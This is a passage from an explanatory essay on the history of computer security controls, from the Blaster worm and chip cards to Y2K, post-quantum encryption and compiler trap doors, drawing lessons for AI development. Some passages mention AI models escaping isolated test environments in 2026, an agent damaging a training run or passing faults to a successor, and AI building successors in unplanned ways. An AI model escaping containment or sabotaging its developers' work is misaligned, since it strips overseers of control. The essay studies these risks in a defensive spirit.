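Microsoft also moved to monthly patches in October 2003 and formalised its Security Development Lifecycle in January 2004, according to a timeline in eWeek. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the lifecycle as a set of security tasks for each stage of writing software, from listing likely attacks during design to reviewing the finished code. In Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*, a Microsoft employee says that Blaster and the January 2003 worm Slammer were "orders of magnitude" more serious than Code Red. The memo had set a direction before those two worms, but Microsoft changed the firewall setting only after them. Microsoft paid for the redesign because it was afraid of losing customers, who had paid for most of the cleanup.

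### Chip cards in the United States

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data much less useful in a shop. French banks had put chips in their cards by the early 1990s, and Europay, Mastercard and Visa published a common standard in the mid-1990s.

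American banks and shops kept the magnetic stripe for about twenty more years. Chip cards and chip readers were of little use without each other, so neither banks nor shops gained much by switching first. They were in a similar position to the two airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model, where neither wants to pay for screening unless the other does. Shops also had reason to wait because when someone paid in person with a counterfeit card, the bank that had issued the real one usually took the loss.

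Large thefts of card data did not end the deadlock or lead directly to chip cards. The retailer TJX disclosed in January 2007 that thieves had taken the details of at least 45 million cards, and the payment processor Heartland disclosed in January 2009 a breach that involved roughly 130 million.

On 9 August 2011, Visa announced that from 1 October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards would shift from the customer's bank to the shop or its bank if the customer had been issued a chip card and the shop could not read the chip. Mastercard announced a similar plan in January 2012. The rule did not require shops to buy chip readers, but it gave them a financial reason to do so. Visa presented the plan partly as preparation for mobile payments, so fraud was not its only motive.

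The Target breach came more than two years later, between 27 November and 15 December 2013, when thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the company's systems. Visa kept its October 2015 date. Target told Congress that it would have chip readers in its shops by early 2015, about six months sooner than planned. Other companies may also have hurried, but Target's is the only documented acceleration.

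Target put its own costs at $292 million and expected insurance to cover $90 million of that, while banks paid to replace many of the stolen cards. Chips in the cards would have made the stolen numbers harder to use in shops, but would not have kept the thieves out of Target's network. As in Britain, they would also have pushed some of the fraud towards purchases made without the card.

### Encrypted web connections

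Websites have been able to encrypt their connections since 1995, when Netscape released the first public version of the necessary protocol. For the next 15 years, many sites encrypted only the page where users typed their password and sent everything else unencrypted, so someone on the same public wireless network could take over another person's account without knowing the password. In June 2009 a group of security researchers publicly asked Google to encrypt all of Gmail by default, and Google did so in January 2010.

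In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people with no technical skill carry out this attack. Firesheep is hard to classify because Butler presented it as a demonstration, but it caused incidents as soon as people used it on strangers. Facebook offered full encryption as an option three months after its release but didn't make it the default for everyone until July 2013.

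By that time Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had given journalists documents on how American and British agencies collected internet traffic in bulk. His disclosures, which began in June 2013, made encryption much more urgent for technology companies, but Facebook had already begun changing its default in November 2012. Google had also approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centres, and sped up the work after the disclosures.

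To offer encryption, a website needs a certificate, a digital document that lets browsers check that they have reached the right site. Small sites struggled with this because certificates usually cost money and owners had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, made certificates free and automated their installation and renewal. Its founders had started work in 2012 and incorporated its parent organisation in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. The service opened to the public in December 2015, when Firefox loaded about 40% of pages over encrypted connections. That share passed half in early 2017. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began to mark every unencrypted page as "not secure".

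Sponsors, including browser makers, paid for Let's Encrypt, which removed one of the main reasons for small sites to delay adopting HTTPS. Nobody has a good estimate of what users lost in the years before then.

### Does security only ever follow disaster?

| Control | Warning or earlier harm | Control available | Incident | General use or rule in force | Delay after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
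| Emergency response team | December 1973 (Metcalfe) | None before the worm | November 1988 (Morris worm) | November 1988 | 12 days |
| Firewall on by default | November 1988 (Morris worm) | October 2001 | August 2003 (Blaster) | August 2004 | 1 year |
| Chip cards in the US | January 2007 (TJX) | Mid-1990s | December 2013 (Target) | October 2015 | 22 months |
| Encrypted web connections | June 2009 (letter to Google) | 1995 | October 2010 (Firesheep), June 2013 (Snowden) | Early 2017 | About 6 years, about 3½ years |

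Security controls don't always follow a disaster. Visa set its date before the Target breach, and Google encrypted Gmail before Firesheep. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces computer security standards back to the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time and defence and intelligence agencies worried that users would see one another's data. Baker considers sixty years of such standards a partial success at best, so starting early didn't guarantee a good result.

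These cases better support a weaker claim, that the control reached most users only after an incident, even when it had been available for years. The last column of the table does not measure how much the incident mattered. American shops would have faced the liability shift in October 2015 with or without the Target breach, so the 22-month gap is almost no evidence of the breach's influence. The link is much stronger for the firewall, because Microsoft had left the setting alone for nearly two years and announced the change within days of Blaster.

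The delay also depends on which incident is treated as the start. It grows from one year to three years if the Windows case starts with Code Red, and from 22 months to almost nine years if the card case starts with TJX.

### Equifax and the law that did not come

The US credit-rating agency Equifax announced in September 2017 that attackers had stolen the personal data of more than 143 million people, including social security numbers. A patch for the flaw they used was already available, and Equifax blamed a single employee for forgetting to install it. Fiebig (2019) argues in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* that this explanation points to poor management, because a well-run company monitors its patches and alerts someone more senior when one is overdue. Equifax was certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

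Large incidents do not reliably produce new rules. Congress passed no general data-security law after the Equifax breach, even though the victims included a large share of American adults and members had been introducing data-security bills since 2005. Other companies therefore did not have to meet a new national standard. Congress did pass a law in May 2018 that let people freeze their credit files for free, but it left in place a patchwork of state laws, including those that require companies to disclose breaches. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal and state authorities.

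This is partly because the people who suffered had little power over the company. Equifax sells credit ratings to banks, mobile phone companies and other businesses, and Fiebig points out that it lost none of those customers' data. The people whose data it did lose could punish it only by refusing contracts with every business that used its ratings. After Code Red, by contrast, the Microsoft customers who had suffered could choose another web server. The bills in Congress also faced a long dispute over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, and a breach could not settle that dispute.

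Two of Fiebig's other cases show that an incident may have little effect on anyone except the victim, or may lead to the wrong control. In 2017, the NotPetya malware reached the shipping company Maersk through its Kiev office and spread through its whole network, costing Maersk $200 million to $300 million in revenue. Dividing the network into separate parts would have confined the damage to Ukraine, and security experts had recommended this since the Morris worm. Fiebig assumes Maersk has now done it, but Maersk did not publish what it learned in rebuilding its systems, so other companies with the same weakness learned little from its loss.

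In 2012, after a report about its weak login system, the dating app Grindr added encryption of its own design. Two students broke it the following year and showed that an attacker could read users' private messages. This was especially dangerous for users in countries that prosecute gay people. Users had few alternatives, no regulator fined the company, and the press continued to report security or privacy problems at Grindr almost every year.

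### What famous incidents leave out

A list of famous incidents can greatly exaggerate the share of controls that were adopted late. Suppose that engineers identify 100 dangers. They adopt a control early against 60 of them, which prevents an incident in 50 cases. They wait on the other 40, and an incident follows each time. A historian who starts from the incidents finds 50 cases, of which 40 (80%) have a late control, although the engineers were late for only 40% of the dangers. The numbers are invented, but such a list always overstates the share of late controls as long as early controls prevent some incidents.

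Historians can make a different mistake by choosing only cases that had both an incident and a new control. All four cases in the table are of this kind, which makes incidents seem more likely to bring about controls than they are. The TJX, Heartland and Equifax breaches help correct this impression, because they were large and public but were followed by much less change than people expected. There may also be many worms, unlike Blaster, after which nobody changed a default setting, but few people write histories of them.

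Warnings have the same problem. After an incident, someone can nearly always find an old document that predicted it. The people who ignored it look foolish, even though they may have received hundreds of other warnings about things that never happened. Metcalfe was right about passwords, but the network ran for 15 years after his warning before a worm exploited weak ones on a large scale. Judging whether ignoring him was a mistake would require a count of the equally plausible warnings that came to nothing, which nobody kept.

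Secrecy also hides incidents. The public learned about the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid code in a software company's updates, because one of the victims noticed it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from isolated test environments. In a Harvard Gazette interview published afterwards, *When AI goes rogue*, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says the public can't know whether such escapes had already happened a hundred times that year. If they had, a control that seemed to follow the first public incident quickly could have come long after the first actual one. Mickens also recalls that a year earlier, some people had dismissed his group's work on preventing such escapes as a defence against science fiction.

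### What aviation did after accidents

In 1960, two airliners collided over Brooklyn in conditions similar to those of a collision four years before. Fiebig compares early aviation's repeated mistakes with those of computer security today. According to his account, which relies on a history of commercial aviation by T. A. Heppenheimer, the important change after Brooklyn was how the authorities used the findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, held a thorough public inquiry into the causes, worked out which actions would have prevented the collision, and made those actions mandatory for every airline.

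By 1989, two planes passing two miles apart could set off an inquiry as thorough as the one after the 1960 collision. This gave regulators information without anyone being harmed, much as a demonstration does in computer security. It also reduced the selection problem, since an inquiry into a near miss can show both which safeguards worked and which failed.

Aviation had advantages that computer security lacks. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a company may never discover that someone has copied its data. Passengers are the airlines' customers, so airlines lose money when people are afraid to fly. A regulator can ban an unsafe airline from landing, but it can't easily cut off a foreign website. Almost every country now has computer emergency teams, but Fiebig notes that most have no power to investigate an incident that the victim has not reported.

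He proposes public investigations of major computer incidents and a new set of mandatory practices based only on their findings. A company would pay no fine for a breach that the existing rules had not covered. A company that broke a rule would be fined a small share of its revenue, and the fine would double with each repetition. Leniency toward first failures is meant to encourage openness, and it would also suit a young industry in which many failures are new.

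The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Fiebig acknowledges. Computer incidents far outnumber plane crashes, so investigators would have to choose among them. He also presents the scheme as a vision that needs testing. His short history doesn't separate the effect of public inquiries from that of improvements in radar and aircraft over the same decades. And even a good inquiry produces rules for the kind of accident that has already happened. Such rules work well if the next plane resembles the last one, but AI systems change faster, and an AI system that builds its successor may change in ways its developers did not plan.

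### When an incident leads to a control

An incident seems most likely to bring a control into general use when people can see the loss, when someone has already built the control, and when one party can change the default or decide who pays. Blaster met all three conditions. Its effects were obvious to millions of users, the firewall already existed in an early form, and Microsoft could turn it on for everyone with a single update. The work still took a year, and it would probably have taken longer if Microsoft had needed to invent a firewall first.

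The Morris worm is a partial exception, because no response team existed before it. DARPA could create one quickly because the control consisted of people rather than software. The vendors' patches came slowly after the same visible incident, because no single party was in charge. Web encryption also spread slowly while thousands of site owners had to act separately. It spread faster after Let's Encrypt removed the cost and browser makers changed what visitors saw.

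Organizations with the power to act don't always use it. After the TJX and Heartland breaches, the loss was visible and the chip was an established technology, so Visa could have announced a liability shift years earlier than it did. It acted when it also had a commercial interest in new ways to pay. After the Equifax breach, Congress had the power to set a national rule but could not agree on one. Four cases chosen partly because they ended in a control can't prove that these conditions are sufficient, and the failures suggest they are not.

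AI developers are well placed to meet one of the conditions, because a company that runs its newest models internally can change its own agents' permissions without waiting for customers to install anything. It can also build and test isolation or tamper-proof logs before it needs them, as Microsoft had done, imperfectly, with its firewall. The visibility condition is harder to meet. When an agent damages a training run or passes a fault to a successor, the developer may be the only party able to notice, and there are no affected banks or airline passengers to complain.

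## Computer security controls that came before the attack

Engineers and governments have sometimes acted on a warning or a demonstration alone, before the main harm that people feared. They did so from 1970 for shared military computers, in the 1990s for programs that stored years as two digits, in 2008 for a flaw in the internet's naming system, and from 2016 for quantum computers. Some of the resulting controls reached hundreds of millions of users, while others had almost no buyers.

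### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, US defence agencies wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly moved unclassified cargo but occasionally flew secret missions with the same crews. It wanted staff without a security clearance to keep using the computer that held the secret schedules. A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware studied the problem from 1967 to 1969. In its 1970 report, the task force warned that no computer of the time could safely keep uncleared users away from secret data, and that commercial software was unlikely to have the necessary controls.

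A second panel, led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser, met six times in 1972. It estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year, and it proposed a remedy called the reference monitor, a part of the operating system that checks every attempt to reach data against a policy, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Air Force testers soon warned that a tampered compiler could plant hidden access in other programs. An attempt to build a system with a reference monitor had collapsed by 1976 for lack of money. According to Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steven Lipner, who later announced the change to the Windows XP firewall, had worked on the Airlift Command's problem in 1971.

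The Defense Department then decided to grade commercial products instead of building its own. It set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and published its criteria in August 1983. The criteria, called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, sorted products into classes, each of which included the requirements of the one below.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
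|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears deleted data before reusing the space | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels secret data and enforces clearances, whatever the file's owner wants | 28 |
| B2 | A structured design and a search for hidden channels between users | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core that works as a reference monitor | 5 |
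| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security policy | 4 |

These totals are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of the same products. The evaluation centre had expected vendors to start at C2, move on to B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then do the real work at B2 and above. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or higher.

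The government tried to create demand with a 1987 policy that required agencies processing national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 24 evaluations of all classes in the eight years to 1991 and 52 in the next seven. But the policy required only the class that ordinary products could nearly meet already, so it gave nobody a reason to buy anything stronger. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 product and then gave it to a security consultancy.

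Companies also did not want the clearances and labels that the higher evaluation classes offered. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system built on those rules proved almost unusable. Evaluators and vendors argued for years over what the criteria meant, and vendors hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did little to guide the programmers.

Computers were meanwhile increasingly being networked. The Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question*, a retrospective by Schaefer, who contributed to the book. Windows NT 3.5 got its C2 rating on condition that networking was off, according to The Register, as quoted by Linux Today.

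Ware's task force was right about the danger, but the controls the Orange Book prescribed were at best a partial solution. C2 features such as logging are common today, though vendors might have added them without the Orange Book. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014, the American successor to the evaluation centre stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

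Lipner concludes that the negatives outweigh the positives. He spent much of his career with vendors, who resented the evaluations, but he also had some reason to defend the Orange Book because he reviewed it before publication. Baker, whose account is one of eight case studies Microsoft gathered for AI policy, thinks standards and testing still come closest to an answer, despite their record.

### Two-digit years

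Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. Many programmers had expected their software to be out of use by 2000, so there seemed to be little harm in waiting.

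The danger of the Y2K bug was unusually easy to demonstrate, because an engineer could set a test machine's clock forward and watch what happened. A few incidents also happened early, such as shop terminals rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000, but these were small compared with what people feared for payrolls, banks and power companies.

Many authorities could compel repairs in part of the world, though none could compel them everywhere. In the United States, President Clinton made the heads of federal agencies responsible for their own systems in February 1998. Bank regulators set deadlines and could punish banks that missed them, and the stock market regulator required listed companies to disclose their readiness. Large companies demanded assurances from their suppliers. Congress also limited the use of readiness statements as evidence in lawsuits, which removed one of the reasons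 executives gave Gordon and Loeb for secrecy.

A common estimate of the work's worldwide cost was about $300 billion, and some estimates were much higher. The US government put the national cost at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion for federal agencies. All these figures are rough, partly because many companies took the opportunity to replace computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

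Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but the date fault was real and could hurt people where repairs had missed it. The US military lost some of its ability to process spy-satellite data for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had little trouble. This is a fair objection to the most frightening predictions, but it is weak evidence that the repairs were unnecessary, because those countries generally relied less on computers and many of their organisations used imported software that foreign vendors had already fixed. They had also started late, when tools and experience were available.

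Fixing each program after it failed might have been cheaper for minor systems, but it would have been a bad plan for a bank's central records, because thousands of other organisations would have needed the same programmers in the same week. Barth's reactive defender can move its budget after each attack, but here most of the failures would have happened at once. The repairs to critical systems were probably justified, but some of the other spending probably wasn't.

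### Kaminsky's flaw and the deeper fix

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Most people's computers ask a server called a resolver, which looks up the address and stores it for later requests. If an attacker gets the resolver to store a false address, everyone who relies on that resolver may connect to the attacker's machine without noticing.

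DNS resolvers recognised a genuine answer mainly by a random number with 65,536 possible values. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for an attacker to keep guessing until a forged answer got through. He told a small group of DNS experts, and 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters at the end of March to agree on a fix. Microsoft, Cisco and other vendors all released patches on 8 July.

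The patches made a resolver vary a second number, the port it sent its question from. A forger now had to match both numbers, which raised the possible combinations from 65,536 to as many as 4 billion. Daniel Bernstein had built the same defence into his DNS software years earlier, so vendors could have adopted it before anyone demonstrated the attack.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until he gave a talk on 6 August, which would have given network operators 29 days to install the patch. The details leaked after 13 days. Attack programs appeared within days of the leak, and before the end of July attackers had redirected users of an AT&T server in Texas. Among people who tested their resolver on Kaminsky's website, the share with a vulnerable one fell from 86% in the first days to 52% about two weeks later. This was a self-selected group, but the fall was fast for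 a patch that no law required.

No authority ordered any of this. A few vendors controlled most of the software, and operators installed a free update, although some then had to adjust firewalls that undid its effect. The attacks that followed the leak showed that the vendors were right to hurry.

The patch only made forgery harder. DNSSEC, a set of extensions that attach a digital signature to each answer, lets a resolver detect a forgery. Engineers published the first version in 1997, eleven years before Kaminsky's discovery. In August 2008, the US government ordered federal agencies to sign their domains by December 2009, and the managers of the central DNS directory signed it in July 2010.

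Outside government, DNSSEC spread slowly. By the mid-2020s, fewer than one in ten .com names had signatures, and only about a third of the world's users had resolvers that checked them. A signature protects users only if the domain owner adds it and the user's resolver checks it, so neither side gains much by going first. A mistake with the signatures can also make a site unreachable. The quick patch made DNSSEC less urgent, and encrypted web connections gave users another way to detect a false site.

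### Encryption before the quantum computer

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. As far as the public knows, nobody has built such a machine. In November 2024, GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that some experts expected one within 10 to 20 years.

Waiting for the first attack is especially risky with encryption, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Cryptographers often use a rule that they credit to the mathematician Michele Mosca. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and such a computer arrives in z years, some data will become readable too early whenever x + y is greater than z. With x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, for example, messages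 sent under the old encryption between years 2 and 5 become readable while they still need to be secret. Upgrading the encryption later can't protect messages already copied, just as adding security controls later can't protect model weights already stolen.

NIST, the US standards agency, began a public process to choose replacements in 2016 and released three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a project page of NCCoE, the agency's cybersecurity centre. The eight years gave researchers time to find flaws in the candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before anyone depended on it.

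The standards are mandatory for federal systems, but NIST only recommends them to everyone else (Wiley Connect, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NSA (2022) had already announced future requirements for national security systems, which hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The original target date for those systems was 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). In 2024, the White House estimated that moving other federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

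Browsers have adopted post-quantum encryption faster than web servers have. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, use it. Only 18% of origin servers, the machines that websites run on, support it. These figures cover only Cloudflare's own traffic and customers, as IlSoftware.it's *Il tuo browser usa già crittografia post-quantum* points out, so the shares for the whole internet may differ. Browser makers and Cloudflare turned the encryption on by default, without most users knowing, but thousands of website owners have to upgrade their servers separately.

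Cloudflare had postponed the other half of the work, on the certificates that prove a site's identity. This order made sense because an eavesdropper can collect messages years before having a quantum computer to decrypt them, while a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the deception. Certificates with the new algorithms also add about 15 kilobytes to a connection, so Cloudflare plans to use a more compact kind.

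### The NSA's warning of December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. One described a new quantum attack, found by an unreleased version of Claude. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including a false claim that someone had broken RSA, the best-known older system. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack posed no immediate danger and that the other three papers supported the security of lattice systems.

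Two days later, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to the new encryption immediately. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some encryption in current use. It did not identify the companies, algorithms or discoveries. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* places the warning after Anthropic's papers, while Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) attributes it to something else. The second reading fits the NSA's words better, since Anthropic's attack was on the new standards, which the NSA was urging people to adopt. But Freedom Bunker is a weak source, and only people the government briefed can settle the question.

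OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement supporting the government's advice, along with Google, Apple, Microsoft and others. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic made the undisclosed discoveries. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that officials had briefed his company and called the matter "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

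In a calmer joint statement, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements are compatible if the discoveries weaken a few systems now, or many systems later. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

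The day after the NSA's warning, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for finishing the switch to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* kept the company's deadline at 2029. American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031. Cloudflare could react quickly because the algorithms already existed and most of its traffic already used them.

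Some equipment will be much harder to change. In its list of actions, the NSA prioritizes the code and chips that check a device's own software, which the owner may be unable to update after purchase. The agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix immediately.

Nobody knows yet whether this early control was the right choice. If a machine able to break the old encryption arrives in the 2030s, NIST will have started just in time, or slightly late for secrets that must be kept for a long time. If no such machine arrives, much of the money will have gone toward protection against a threat that never materialized, unless AI finds a way to break the old encryption on ordinary computers.

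### Why successful prevention leaves little proof

Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and it pays for repairs that would prevent trouble 95% of the time if so. If nothing then happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%. The organisation has learned almost nothing, because it would have expected this outcome whether or not the danger was real.

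A similar organisation that made no repairs would learn much more. If the danger were real, it would have only, say, a 10% chance of avoiding trouble, so avoiding it would reduce the probability that the danger was real from 50% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the best evidence about prevention comes from those who took no preventive action.

That comparison helped show that the Kaminsky patch was worthwhile, because attackers struck servers that still lacked it. It counted against the Orange Book, because evaluated products turned out to be as easy to break into as unevaluated ones. The comparison was less clear for the year 2000 repairs, because countries that made fewer of them also differed in how much they used computers.

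Many people still remember the year 2000 problem as a false alarm, and they may cite it when someone asks for money to prevent an unseen danger. After a quiet year, a manager who paid for repairs looks wasteful next to one who skipped them and got lucky. Bosses who reward managers on results alone will gradually promote the lucky ones.

Engineers can collect better evidence before they make the repair. A record of what an unrepaired test machine did when its clock reached 2000 would still be convincing years later. Outsiders can't collect such evidence when the problem is kept secret. The NSA may have good reasons to hide what it learned in 2026, but if nothing goes wrong, sceptics won't be able to tell whether the hurry was justified.

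### Why some early controls spread

| Control | Who could compel it | Date | Who did most of the work | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 | US government, as a buyer | 1992 | Vendors | Most major vendors' operating systems |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Nobody in practice | None | Vendors | 15 evaluations in 15 years |
| Year 2000 repairs | Governments and regulators, each in part | 1 January 2000 | Owners of each system | Most large organisations in rich countries |
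| Kaminsky patch | Nobody | Joint release on 8 July 2008 | Vendors and network operators | About half of those tested in two weeks |
| DNSSEC | US government, for its agencies | December 2009 for agencies | Domain owners and network operators | Under a tenth of .com names by the mid-2020s |
| Post-quantum encryption | US government, for its own systems | 2035, then earlier | Browser makers, network companies and site owners | 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, 18% of origin servers |

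A fixed deadline, a convincing demonstration, a small number of parties and little burden on users seem to help a control get adopted. The most informative comparisons are between two controls for the same danger. Kaminsky's demonstration was equally good evidence for the patch and for DNSSEC, but a few vendors could deliver the patch, while DNSSEC needed separate work from millions of domain owners. The two shares for post-quantum encryption differ in much the same way. The Orange Book defined both C2 and the upper classes, but only C2 had a deadline and a cost that vendors would accept.

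None of the four conditions is essential. The year 2000 repairs involved a vast number of parties and were very expensive, but they went ahead because nobody could postpone the date and each organisation expected to suffer from its own failures. The browser makers turned on post-quantum encryption without a known attack or a binding deadline. A control can also be widely adopted and still work poorly, as C2 did against the attacks of the late 1990s.

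Developers of AI that builds AI have no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000, the date Y2K repairs had to meet. A capability threshold is meant to serve as a deadline, but the developer that sets it usually also measures whether a model has reached it, and can change the threshold if a model would reach it sooner than the developer wants.

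## Compilers and build systems, the closest precedent

Programmers write source code, text that other people can read and correct. A processor can only follow instructions coded as numbers, so a program called a compiler translates the source code into an executable, the file that runs. For larger programs, a build system runs the compiler on thousands of files, fetches components that other people wrote, and packages the result. Most users receive only the executable. Someone who inspects the source and then runs the executable is relying on the compiler and build system to have translated the source faithfully.

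A tampered compiler can corrupt every program it translates. It can also corrupt its own successors, because programmers usually compile the new version of a compiler with the old one. Two US Air Force researchers described this danger in 1974, but the US government didn't start setting general rules for build security until 2021.

### The Multics report and Thompson's lecture

Multics was a multi-user operating system that was very secure for its time. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force asked Honeywell, which made Multics, to improve its security further, and that Honeywell at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. The two men then broke into Multics to show that it wasn't.

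Karger and Schell planted a trap door, a hidden way in, that opened only with the right 72-bit key. There are about 4.7 × 10²¹ such keys, so a tester trying a million per second would need about 150 million years to try them all. They put another, harmless trap door into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an odd error appeared during a security audit at General Motors.

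The demonstration achieved its immediate purpose. Honeywell strengthened Multics and shipped the new controls to every customer, so application developers had to make their software work with the controls. On other systems, such controls were optional, and many developers didn't know they existed.

Recompiling a program from clean source code removes a trap door that exists only in the executable, so the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source. The 1974 report explained how an attacker could get around this with a tampered compiler, which could insert the trap door whenever it compiled the operating system. The compiler could also recognise its own source code and insert the tampering into the next compiler. Karger and Schell described this attack but did not carry it out.

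Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, supplied the demonstration in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to understand a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it, and then replaces the number in the source with the symbol. This works because the new compiler already translates the symbol to 11. The number no longer appears anywhere in the source, but every later compiler built from this one inherits it.

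Thompson used the same trick to hide an attack. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password of his choice. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled this version once and then deleted the changes from the source, so anyone who read the source afterwards would find nothing wrong.

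He had taken the idea from an Air Force document whose title he couldn't remember, and Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of their report. By then the Orange Book had a rule based on the 1974 warning. For its highest class, A1, vendors had to build new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler. But few products reached that class, and guarding a compiler doesn't reveal earlier tampering.

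### How independent rebuilding detects tampering

Wheeler (2005) published a practical test in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, twenty-one years after Thompson's lecture appeared in print. In the simplest case, an investigator has a compiler's source code and a suspect executable, A, supposedly compiled from that source by an earlier copy of A.

The investigator compiles the same source with an unrelated compiler, T, to get B. B will look different from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The investigator then compiles the source with B to get C. If A has no hidden addition, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and C should match A bit for bit. If A has a hidden addition that T does not share, C will lack it and the files will differ.

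T only needs to be free of anything that would interfere with this test. The defender can choose T after the attack, or even write it, so the attacker can't easily prepare for it. In his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler extended the method to compilers that were not built with themselves, gave a formal proof, and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted.

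A match means that people can find out what a compiler does by reading its source, as Wheeler explains on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It does not prove that the compiler is harmless, so people still have to read the source.

For other programs, a simpler version of the test is usually enough. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Several organisations can build the program separately and compare the files. If an attacker has tampered with one build machine, its file will differ from the others. If the attacker has an independent 2% chance of getting into each of three machines, the chance of getting into all three is 0.02³, or eight in a million. In practice the chance is higher, because build machines often share tools.

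Most programs fail this test at first for harmless reasons. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps and build folder paths as the most common. An investigator can't tell at a glance whether a difference comes from a timestamp or a backdoor, so developers have to remove the harmless differences before the comparison is useful.

### Why some volunteers started early

Cygnus, a software company, made its builds of the GNU tools reproducible in the early 1990s, but most people forgot about the work, according to Reproducible Builds' *History*. Members of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, suggested the idea in 2000 and again in 2007 and got a cool response both times. In 2011, Bitcoin developers wrote a tool for reproducible builds. In 2013, Mike Perry of the Tor Project introduced reproducible builds for the Tor Browser, which people use to browse the web anonymously. He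 wrote in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* that the work took up all his development time for more than two months.

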